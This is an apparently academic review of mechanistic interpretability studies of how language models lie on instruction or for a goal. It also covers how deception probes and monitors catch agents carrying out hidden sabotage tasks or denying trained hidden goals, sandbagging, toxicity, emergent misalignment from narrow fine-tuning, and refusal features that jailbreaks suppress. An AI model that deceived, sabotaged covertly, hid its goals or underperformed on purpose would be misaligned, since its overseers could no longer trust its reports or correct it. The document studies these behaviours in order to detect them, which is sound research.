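Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the change layer by layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average activations on true and false statements, once with an honest prompt and once with a lying one. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in the late layers. If c(i) is their cosine similarity at layer *i*, the measure of rotation is

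r = max [ c(i) − c(j) ], with i in the first half of the network and j in the second

A value of 0 means no rotation and 2 means a complete reversal. The average over 148 lying prompts was 1.45.

But a similar rotation occurred in a task that involves no lying. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, with a plant on Alice's left. When the question changes from Alice's point of view to Bob's, the correct answer changes from "left" to "right", and the direction that separates left from right rotates by 1.40. Rotation may therefore occur whenever the model must give the opposite of what it first represents, whether or not the answer is honest.

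The measure gave less clear results elsewhere. Sycophancy scored 1.16, but randomly shuffling the truth labels produced a value at least that large about 63% of the time. Ordinary factual errors scored 0.88, which was statistically significant, although the researchers had included them as a control and expected no rotation.

### Tracing one lie about the capital of Australia

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) intervened on MLP layers as well as attention. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions with a lie, and used another model to score how convincing each lie was. They focused on the chat-template tokens between the question and the reply.

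In one prompt, the model is told to lie and asked for the capital of Australia. At the question mark, a logit lens applied to the late layers gives "Canberra" a high probability. The model has evidently recalled the right answer, probably largely through its MLP layers, as in the factual recall experiments.

The next steps happen at the template tokens. Around layer 10, attention there reads from the subject of the question, "Australia", and around layers 11 and 12 it reads from the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues inferred this by blocking attention between specific tokens, five layers at a time, and averaging the effects over 200 examples. Blocking either connection disrupted lying.

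The MLP layers at the template tokens matter too. When the team set the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers to zero at these tokens, the model became much worse at lying if the five were among roughly the first 15 layers, and often told the truth instead. The same intervention had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth, so it hadn't simply broken the model. (The appendix's formula for this experiment names the attention output as the part set to zero, but the text and captions all refer to MLP layers, so this is probably a slip.)

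At one template token, the logit lens shows "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" as competing candidates. Around layer 13, attention moves information from the earlier template tokens to the last token before the reply, and the model answers "Melbourne".

Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens act as a scratchpad, where MLP layers and attention combine the subject with the intention to lie. The order of the steps supports only part of this account. Removing MLP layers had its largest effect around layer 2, but attention doesn't seem to bring in "Australia" and "lie" until layers 10 to 12. The earliest MLP layers may instead prepare the template tokens to attend to those words. If MLP layers do combine the information from the two words, they most likely do so between about layers 10 and 15.

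The list of wrong cities is also hard to interpret. Attention in layer 13 can read only what earlier layers have written, so it can't be reading a city that first appears at a template token in a later layer. A similar rehearsal also occurs when the model answers truthfully.

It's also possible that these MLP layers aren't specific to lying. To lie, the model has to follow an additional instruction and find a plausible wrong answer, so lying may be easier to disrupt than telling the truth. A fairer control would ask for a true answer that takes similar work, such as an Australian city that isn't the capital. If removing the MLP layers also disrupted these true answers, the layers would probably have a more general role.

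Even so, the experiment is good evidence that searching only attention heads would miss part of how this model lies. It doesn't show which type of component matters more, because five whole MLP layers are much larger than one head, although the researchers removed the MLP outputs at only a few tokens. They repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

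### Heads that carry the lie and heads that resist it

Huan and colleagues also removed individual heads in layers 13 and 15, and found that only a few of the 64 made much difference. They then used a greedy search across the whole model to find the heads whose combined removal reduced lying most. The model nearly always answered the test questions falsely when told to lie and rarely got them wrong otherwise. Removing 12 of its 1,024 heads cut lying to about the rate of ordinary errors.

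Removing 20 heads had a similar effect on a longer answer. When told to make things up about Jeff Bezos, the model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with those heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

Yang and colleagues found that the most influential heads in the same model are in layers 13 to 15. They replaced head outputs in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. Patching a handful of heads produced most of the effect on the answer, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Patching the influential heads also rotated the truth direction, which suggests that the lie and the rotation share a cause. They didn't patch MLP layers.

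The heads in both studies may only pass on the instruction to lie. If so, removing them would make the model answer as usual, much as if the instruction were not in the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that middle-layer heads pass on the signal for following instructions in general. Researchers could test whether the heads in these studies are specific to lying by removing them and checking whether the model still follows other instructions, such as answering in French.

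Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, describes heads with nearly the opposite role. The study ranks each head by how much its output changes between two conditions, such as a user stating a correct belief and a user stating an incorrect one:

importance(head) = ‖ W_O ( v⁺ − v⁻ ) ‖

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the head's average outputs in the two conditions before W_O, its output matrix, is applied. In 12 models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for separating true statements from false ones. In seven models that Pandey also tested on instructed lying, 25% to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying.

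Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist agreeing with false claims. Calling both these and the heads that Huan and colleagues found "lying heads" would be misleading, because removing the shared heads makes the model less honest, whereas removing Huan and colleagues' heads makes a lying model more honest.

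Pandey also ran a control with random heads whose outputs were of similar size, so the results are less likely to merely reflect large outputs. The evidence that factual judgement survives is weaker in some other models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50% after the intervention, but that is no better than guessing if the statements were evenly split between true and false. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, copying clean outputs into the shared heads restored normal behaviour, but removing the heads didn't reliably disrupt it. Other components can apparently compensate for the missing heads, and some of these could be MLP layers, since the study ranked only heads.

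Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base weights but updated the later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Some other change must explain much of the improvement, perhaps in those heads' outputs or in the components that use them. In the refusal experiments, trained MLP weights seemed to use heads that already existed, and the same may have happened here. Transplanting the MLP weights from one model to the other would test this.

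### Lying for a goal

A model that lies on request is following instructions and might not be deceiving the user. Safety researchers worry more about models that lie because it helps them achieve a goal. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied this kind of lying in four reasoning models, using five settings that reward deception but include no instruction to deceive. In one, the model plays a card game in which it can misstate the rank of the cards it puts down. In another, it sells a used car with defects that the buyer doesn't know about.

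To find where a model becomes likely to deceive, they cut its reasoning off after a sentence and generated 50 continuations from there. Let p(k) be the share of continuations that end in deception when the model keeps its first *k* sentences. A point of deceptive commitment is a sentence that raises this share by more than 30 percentage points:

p(k) − p(k−1) > 0.3

Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive examples had such a point. In the others, deception became likely more gradually or was already likely at the start.

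Merrill and Srivastava then searched for attention heads that support these commitments. For each one, they took the deceptive sentence and an honest alternative the model had generated from the same reasoning. They copied head activations from the honest sentence into the deceptive one and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They chose the heads using only the card game, then tested them in the other four settings.

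| Model | Heads chosen | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

Patching these heads reduced the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 45% to 75% in the card game, and by 31% to 77% in the other settings. Patching random heads, including sets drawn from the same layers, usually reduced it by less than 15%, although the reduction reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. The layer-matched control shows that the effect isn't just due to choosing influential layers.

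However, the measure concerns one particular sentence, and the model could deceive in different words. Copying activations from any other plausible sentence might also make the original sentence less likely. As a partial check, the researchers copied activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated examples, which had a smaller effect. A closer control would use a different deceptive sentence from the same point in the reasoning.

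The effect on actual behaviour was smaller. The rate of deception in R1-Distill Qwen-7B fell from 63% to 52% when researchers added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the chosen heads for the first 50 generated tokens. The model could still return to deception after those 50 tokens, so a longer intervention might have worked better.

Some of the behavior counted as deceptive may also be error. In a maze game, for example, the model counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path, even if it has misread the maze. Because the search covered only attention heads, it can't show whether goal-driven lying depends less on MLP layers than instructed lying does.

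Yang and colleagues found that lies a model is instructed to tell look partly like lies it tells without instruction to reach a goal, such as making a sale. They trained classifiers on how activations change from layer to layer, to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and cases in which the model had a reason to lie but didn't, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. A classifier trained on instructed examples was 90% accurate on new instructed examples but only 68% accurate on goal-driven ones. A classifier trained on goal-driven examples was 82% accurate on new examples of that kind and 76% accurate on instructed ones.

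The activations contain some shared signal, but different components may produce it in each kind of lying. Merrill and Srivastava found eight heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B, and Huan and colleagues found 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models derive from the same base model, so researchers could compare the two sets of heads. Removing each set during both kinds of lying would be even more informative.

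### Probes that detect deception

If a model's activations differ when it lies, developers could monitor it with a probe. Inference-time intervention, an early method introduced by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023, works with individual attention heads. Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it trains one truth probe for each head and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a truth direction to those heads' outputs to make the model more truthful. Steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false examples worked better than steering with the direction the probe had learned.

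The method can show that truth is readable from certain heads and that changing their outputs affects the answers, but not that those heads computed what was true. As with harmfulness, they may only be copying what an MLP layer computed at an earlier token.

Most deception probes read the residual stream instead. Bajwa and Poesio trained theirs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 306 true facts, each shown once after a prompt describing an honest assistant and once after a prompt describing a deceptive one. They removed the last five words of each fact, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probes read layer 12 at the remaining words, which were identical in both versions.

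The results depended heavily on the test set. In one set of 54 examples, the honest and deceptive versions had the same answer and differed only in the situation described beforehand. The best probe had an AUC of 0.992 on this set. In a set of 742 role-playing examples, each scenario gave the model a reason to lie and came with both an honest and a deceptive answer. The best probe's AUC on this set was only 0.706.

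The probes may therefore be better at detecting a situation that calls for deception than at detecting a lie. A monitor that uses them could flag a model that has a reason to lie but answers honestly. Model size may also matter, since Bajwa and Poesio report that a similar probe from the safety organisation Apollo Research scored 0.964 on the role-playing examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

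A direction that detects deception may also have little influence on whether the model deceives. Adding the deception directions to the residual stream changed the model's judgments of whether a transcript was deceptive, but on these two tests it had little effect on how deceptive the model's own replies were.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more powerful probes on 163,016 transcripts. The false statements in this dataset mostly contradict something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool the model used. Some of the probes are simple classifiers, and the largest is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

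The researchers tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of simulated tasks. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

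Even gaps that look this small can matter when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began for one agent than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The gap was smaller for the other agents.

These agents had been told to pursue the hidden task, so the results don't directly cover models that choose to deceive for their own goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a closer case, using eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true ones, in which a model denied a goal it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform on maths problems.

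Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the score may be low because the model didn't believe it had the goal when asked. A probe can only detect a lie if the model represents its statement as false at the time. Once the conversation included an example of the model holding back, the AUC rose to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional company only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users, with whom the model behaved normally.

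The probes also had little advantage over asking the model whether it had lied. For hidden goals, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did improve on an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective in this setting, but these results don't show that a probe is necessary.

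None of these scores shows whether attention or MLP layers produced the signal. The before-and-after probes that Weng and colleagues used for harmfulness could help settle this for deception if researchers applied them at the question and template tokens as well as at the reply.

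## Toxicity and emergent misalignment

Preference training can make a language model less toxic, while training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). In both cases, researchers can compare the model before and after training to investigate which weights are responsible for the change. The best-known studies of both behaviours point to MLP layers. But the toxicity researchers searched mainly among MLP neurons, and the emergent misalignment researchers chose in advance which weights training could change.

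### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a linear probe on the final residual stream, averaged over all tokens, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was 94% accurate.

The probe's weight vector *w* and each neuron's output vector *v* have the same dimension as the residual stream. To find neurons that write in a toxic direction, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between *v* and *w* for all 98,304 neurons. They kept the 128 neurons with the highest similarity, then multiplied their output vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which words each neuron makes more likely. Neuron 770 in layer 19 makes swear words more likely, and neuron 771 in layer 12 does the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and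 "arrogant".

Lee and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text and subtracted a multiple of one vector from the final layer's residual stream. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted neuron 770's vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's vector instead.

This shows that the vector points in a toxic direction, but switching the neuron off would have tested the neuron more directly. The subtraction applies whether or not the neuron was active, so it can also cancel toxic contributions from other components.

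Another of their measurements does compare MLP layers with attention. They took 295 prompts that GPT-2 continues with a particular swear word and used a logit lens to follow the word's probability through the network. The largest increases all came at MLP layers. As with refusal, this measures only what each component writes directly, and attention may have supplied the information that activated the MLP neurons.

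### Training that steers around the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then made the model less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Each training example has a prompt with a preferred continuation *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*. The training minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

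DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version. The toxic neurons activated less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to shift the residual stream away from the input patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text and learns to bypass it. When they made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458.

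That recovery is good evidence that the vectors still work after training. It doesn't show that training made the model less toxic by reducing their activation, because increasing the activation of a few toxic neurons could produce toxic text however the training had worked.

It's also unclear how much attention contributed to the shift. Lee and colleagues looked for the shift's source by comparing it with the changes in earlier MLP output vectors. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction, but the changes still contributed to the shift because inactive neurons in GPT-2 usually have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of what they write. The researchers didn't do a similar analysis of the trained attention weights.

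The training data may also favour their account. They created the toxic continuations by using the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text, so the training penalised text produced with the same direction they had used to find the toxic neurons. Training on ordinary human preferences might change a model in ways that fit their account less well.

### How much of the effect the toxic neurons explain

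In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) directly measured how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average activations after training. If DPO works by reducing the toxic neurons' activations, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

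It reproduced rather little, even with the 256 neurons most similar to the toxicity probe:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that now write less toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |

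(GPT-2's scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.)

The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across many neurons. A neuron with activation *m* and output vector *v* writes m(v · w) along the toxicity direction *w*. This amount falls when a neuron whose vector points towards toxicity becomes less active, which is the case Lee and colleagues studied, or when a neuron whose vector points away from toxicity becomes more active. Since activations can be slightly negative, either kind of neuron can start above or below zero, which makes four groups. In Llama the groups are almost equal in size. In GPT-2 only 7% of the neurons that reduced toxicity belong to the group in Lee and colleagues' explanation.

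Patching all four groups together roughly matched DPO, as the last column shows. This is partly because the groups include every MLP neuron whose write along the toxicity direction fell (52% to 58% of the total) and exclude every neuron whose write rose. That selection is probably also why patching could reduce toxicity more than DPO did.

More surprisingly, Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity by editing the original models without using any activations from the trained ones. In Llama, they changed the activations of 55% of MLP neurons by only 1%, raising or lowering each according to which way its vector pointed. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, though the quality of the text declined somewhat. Tiny changes can evidently have a large combined effect when they all push in the same direction, and a search for a few strong neurons would miss them.

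Toxic writing therefore seems to depend heavily on MLP neurons, but the experiments don't show which weights the training had to change. Yang and colleagues patched only MLP neurons, but a neuron's activation depends on its input, so a trained attention layer could have caused some of the shifts they copied. Transplanting the attention weights and the MLP weights separately, as Zong and colleagues did for refusal, would distinguish their effects.

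### Emergent misalignment from a very small adapter

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. In most of this work, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

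Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built much simpler examples, which they call model organisms. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Their smallest version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became broadly misaligned after training a single rank-one LoRA adapter on the output matrix of one MLP layer. If *W* is that matrix and *k* is the list of neuron activations, the layer now writes

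Wk + s (a · k) b

where training sets the vectors *a* and *b*, and *s* is a fixed scale. The adapter can only add more or less of the single vector *b*, depending on which neurons are active. This is the same form of change that ROME makes when it edits a fact.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rank-one experiment with financial advice and also produced a misaligned model. The adapter's direction turned sharply during the first round of training, but unlike Turner and colleagues, Rao and colleagues found no link between this turn and the rate of misalignment. Some of their results depended on the length of the training answers. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to fix the model permanently, but once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, they could misalign it again.

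Larger adapters can cause less misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with adapters on all linear layers. The misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight gave about 0.3%. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task properly, so it uses a general "bad character" that the model can already represent. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* also attributes the misalignment to the adapter's limited capacity, but found the most misalignment at a rank of about 50.

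The pattern isn't general. Drake and Eberstadt found low rates of misalignment at every rank in the 7B and 14B versions, and fine-tuning all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. Still, the pattern is a reason to be careful with the smallest model organisms, because the way they become misaligned may partly reflect how little the fine-tuning was allowed to change.

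### A direction that many components could write

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice change in similar ways. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers to get a misalignment direction. Removing the direction found in one model reduced misalignment in others, and adding it to the original model caused misalignment. The directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

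The directions may be similar because the training sets were similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. If the direction depends on the training data, the components that write it may too, so a result from one model organism might not apply to another.

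Nadaf found a related set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, and compared the activations. The main differences form a small group of directions called the "persona subspace". When this subspace was added to the residual stream of the model, still without any harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) found similar features with sparse autoencoders.

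This weakens the case that MLP layers have a special role. If adding the right vector to the residual stream is enough to cause misalignment, then any component that can write that vector should be able to cause it, including the output matrix of either an MLP or an attention layer.

By contrast, removing the subspace from the residual stream throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. When Nadaf removed a random subspace instead, the rate was 27.5%. Removing the original subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have blocked the training itself and not just its spread to other subjects.

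A further experiment suggests that training can produce misalignment without the trained weights writing directly to the persona subspace. Nadaf trained only the attention and MLP output matrices, which made 26.7% of answers misaligned. Preventing those matrices from changing along the persona subspace left the rate at 26.6%. Allowing them to change only along it still gave 11.5%, so writing directly to the subspace can also produce misalignment. When the matrices can't write to it, they presumably write something else, which later layers turn into the persona.

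### Five attention heads in models with adapters everywhere

The evidence so far has pointed to MLP layers, but specific attention heads have also been linked to emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one of the three kinds of bad advice, with adapters on both attention and MLP layers. They copied one head's output at a time from each trained model into the original model and measured how far this moved layer 23's activations along the misalignment direction. Three of the five heads with the largest effect were the same in all three models.

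They then had the trained models write answers while replacing the outputs of their top five heads with the original model's outputs on the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
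| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

That's a large effect for five of the model's 576 heads, and the answers stayed coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but in every model the top five heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets.

Replacing the five heads' outputs with those from the original model undoes any training of the heads themselves. Because the original heads had also received the original model's inputs, the replacement also blocks whatever the trained model's heads were passing on from earlier layers, including changes made by MLP adapters. The result therefore doesn't establish that emergent misalignment is located in attention, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the method can't identify which weight changes were responsible. They could test whether changes to the heads' own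 weights were responsible by removing the adapters from just these five heads and running them on the trained model's residual stream.

The heads also account for only part of the change. Copying all five into the original model produced 22% of the full shift along the misalignment direction for medical advice, 48% for financial advice and 52% for sports. Other heads or MLP layers must produce the rest, but the search scored only heads.

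### Where the adapter sits and where the computation happens

An adapter experiment shows that changing the weights in one place is enough to produce a behaviour. Because the experimenter chose the place, the result can't show that ordinary training would change the same weights, or that changing others wouldn't work. Hase and colleagues made a similar point about facts, finding that edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

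Small adapters are also good at teaching models ordinary skills. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single well-placed adapter, with 0.7% of the usual number of trainable weights, did better on average than adapters spread through the whole model at mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions. This result doesn't show that mathematical ability is located in one matrix.

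An adapter's effects can also appear mostly in components it does not modify. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices of attention, then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP layer to measure how much that layer contributed to the change in the model's predictions. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, although their weights had not changed. An adapter on an MLP layer could likewise depend on later attention heads for its effect.

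No one appears to have run a matched comparison of attention and MLP adapters for emergent misalignment, and results for other behaviours differ. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained rank-one adapters on both components to improve reasoning. Removing all the attention adapters afterwards left the model better than before training, while removing all the MLP adapters severely damaged it. This test is more informative than training adapters on only one component, because training could use either. But the MLP adapters had more weights because MLP matrices are larger, and adapters trained together may not work separately.

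For safety training, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that adapters on MLP layers alone gave about the same balance of safety and ability as adapters on both MLP layers and attention. It didn't test attention alone. Within the MLP layers, adapters on the output matrix, which Turner and colleagues used, did noticeably worse than adapters on the up matrix, so the output matrix isn't generally the best site.

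*Where did Controversial go?*, an informal write-up, describes fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter safety classifier on data with only two labels, safe and unsafe. The classifier stopped using its third label, "controversial", whether the adapters were on attention only or on MLP layers only. The training data caused the change, and adapting either component was enough to produce it.

### What a matched attention adapter would have to show

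The closest attention counterpart to the smallest model organism would be an adapter on the attention output matrix in the same layer, trained on the same data. Both adapters would add a multiple of one learned vector to the residual stream. They would differ only in what determines the multiple, which is the combined output of the heads for the attention adapter and the activations of the MLP neurons for the MLP adapter. An adapter on the query or key matrices would be a different experiment, because it would change which positions the heads attend to.

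Even this pair can't match in both rank and number of weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, a rank-one adapter has 18,944 weights on the MLP output matrix and 10,240 on the attention output matrix. Raising the attention adapter to rank two brings it close, at 20,480 weights, but also lets it write a second vector. Researchers could run both versions of the attention adapter, tune the learning rate separately for each adapter, and repeat the comparison in several layers with several random seeds.

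They would also need to check that both models learned to give the narrow bad advice equally well and were equally coherent. If the attention adapter then caused just as much misalignment on other subjects, the MLP result would be weak evidence about location. If it taught the model the narrow advice but the misalignment hardly spread, that would be evidence that MLP output weights matter for the spread. Equal results seem more likely, because adding a suitable vector to the residual stream is enough to cause misalignment.

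A failure to learn even the narrow advice would be harder to interpret, because a component can be essential to a behaviour and still be a bad place to train it. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) studied hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. In one type of hybrid, the recurrent layers contributed most when the model ran, yet putting adapters on them lowered scores by up to 14.8 percentage points, and training attention worked better.

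## Feature studies and circuit maps

Ablation, patching and weight transplants can show that a component matters to a behaviour, but they reveal little about what it computes. Researchers who want to know the steps of that computation look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform one task. The components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or more readable units called features. The choice of component and the choice of task both affect which parts of the model appear responsible for the behaviour.

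### Two tasks in the same model

One of the best-known early circuits consists almost entirely of attention heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They studied incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

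The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to turn attention at the end of the sentence away from "John", and "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages but left the MLP layers running normally, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for "Mary" over "John". In a separate check, only the first MLP layer had a large effect when the researchers disabled it.

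In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied the same model on a different task and found that MLP layers did the central step. Their prompts looked like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is any number greater than 32. A few heads in the middle layers bring information about "32" to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP layers then make larger numbers more likely. This "greater-than" circuit kept about 90% of the model's preference for valid years.

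The tasks explain much of the difference. "Mary" is already in the first prompt, so the model only has to select and copy it. The second prompt contains no later year, so the model has to compute which numbers would fit. Studying only one of these tasks could easily have given the wrong idea of which components are important in GPT-2.

Refusal looks more like the greater-than task, because the words "I can't help" are not in the request. This similarity is a reason to look at MLP layers, but it doesn't prove that they produce the refusal.

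### Sparse autoencoders and the three places to train them

Heads, layers and even single neurons often take part in many unrelated tasks. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over several. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero:

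f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b) + c )

x = W_dec f + b + error

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Each number in *f* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's vector. The autoencoder is trained to keep the error small while using few features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Each autoencoder in one public set for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features, eight for every number in the original vector.

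Researchers can train an autoencoder on any of three places in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream. Features from the attention output describe the information that layer's heads have just brought in, and features from the MLP output describe what the MLP layer has just added. Features from the residual stream describe everything the model represents at that depth.

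Researchers have used attention-output features to refine their account of the "Mary and John" circuit. They had thought that the model tracked the positions of the names, but the features suggested that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and".

Residual-stream features are the most common in work on safety, but they provide the least information about components. A feature's activation depends on the stream, which is the sum of everything written to it so far. Many attention and MLP layers may each have contributed to that activation, as with the refusal direction that Siu and colleagues broke down. Finding a "refusal feature" at layer 15 therefore doesn't show that layer 15 produced it, or which type of component did.

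### Harm features and refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses residual-stream features to study how recognising harm leads to refusal in safety-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers took the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on whether the model refused or answered. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), and the others, which were specific to certain categories, harm features.

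Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The harm features evidently help activate the refusal features, but about half of the activity came from sources the experiment didn't identify.

The labels are open to question because a feature that appears in every category might represent harmful requests in general and still be labeled a refusal feature. The jailbreak measurements give the labels some support. When a disguised request got past Llama's refusal, the model's refusal features were 40% less active than on a plainly worded version of the same request, while its harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the separation was less clear.

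Refusal features were most active at the chat-template tokens after the request, whereas many harm features were active on words within it. Attention therefore has to carry the harm features' influence from those words to the template tokens. Yeo and colleagues left autoencoders on attention and MLP outputs to future work, so their results don't show whether an MLP layer then computes refusal features from that information.

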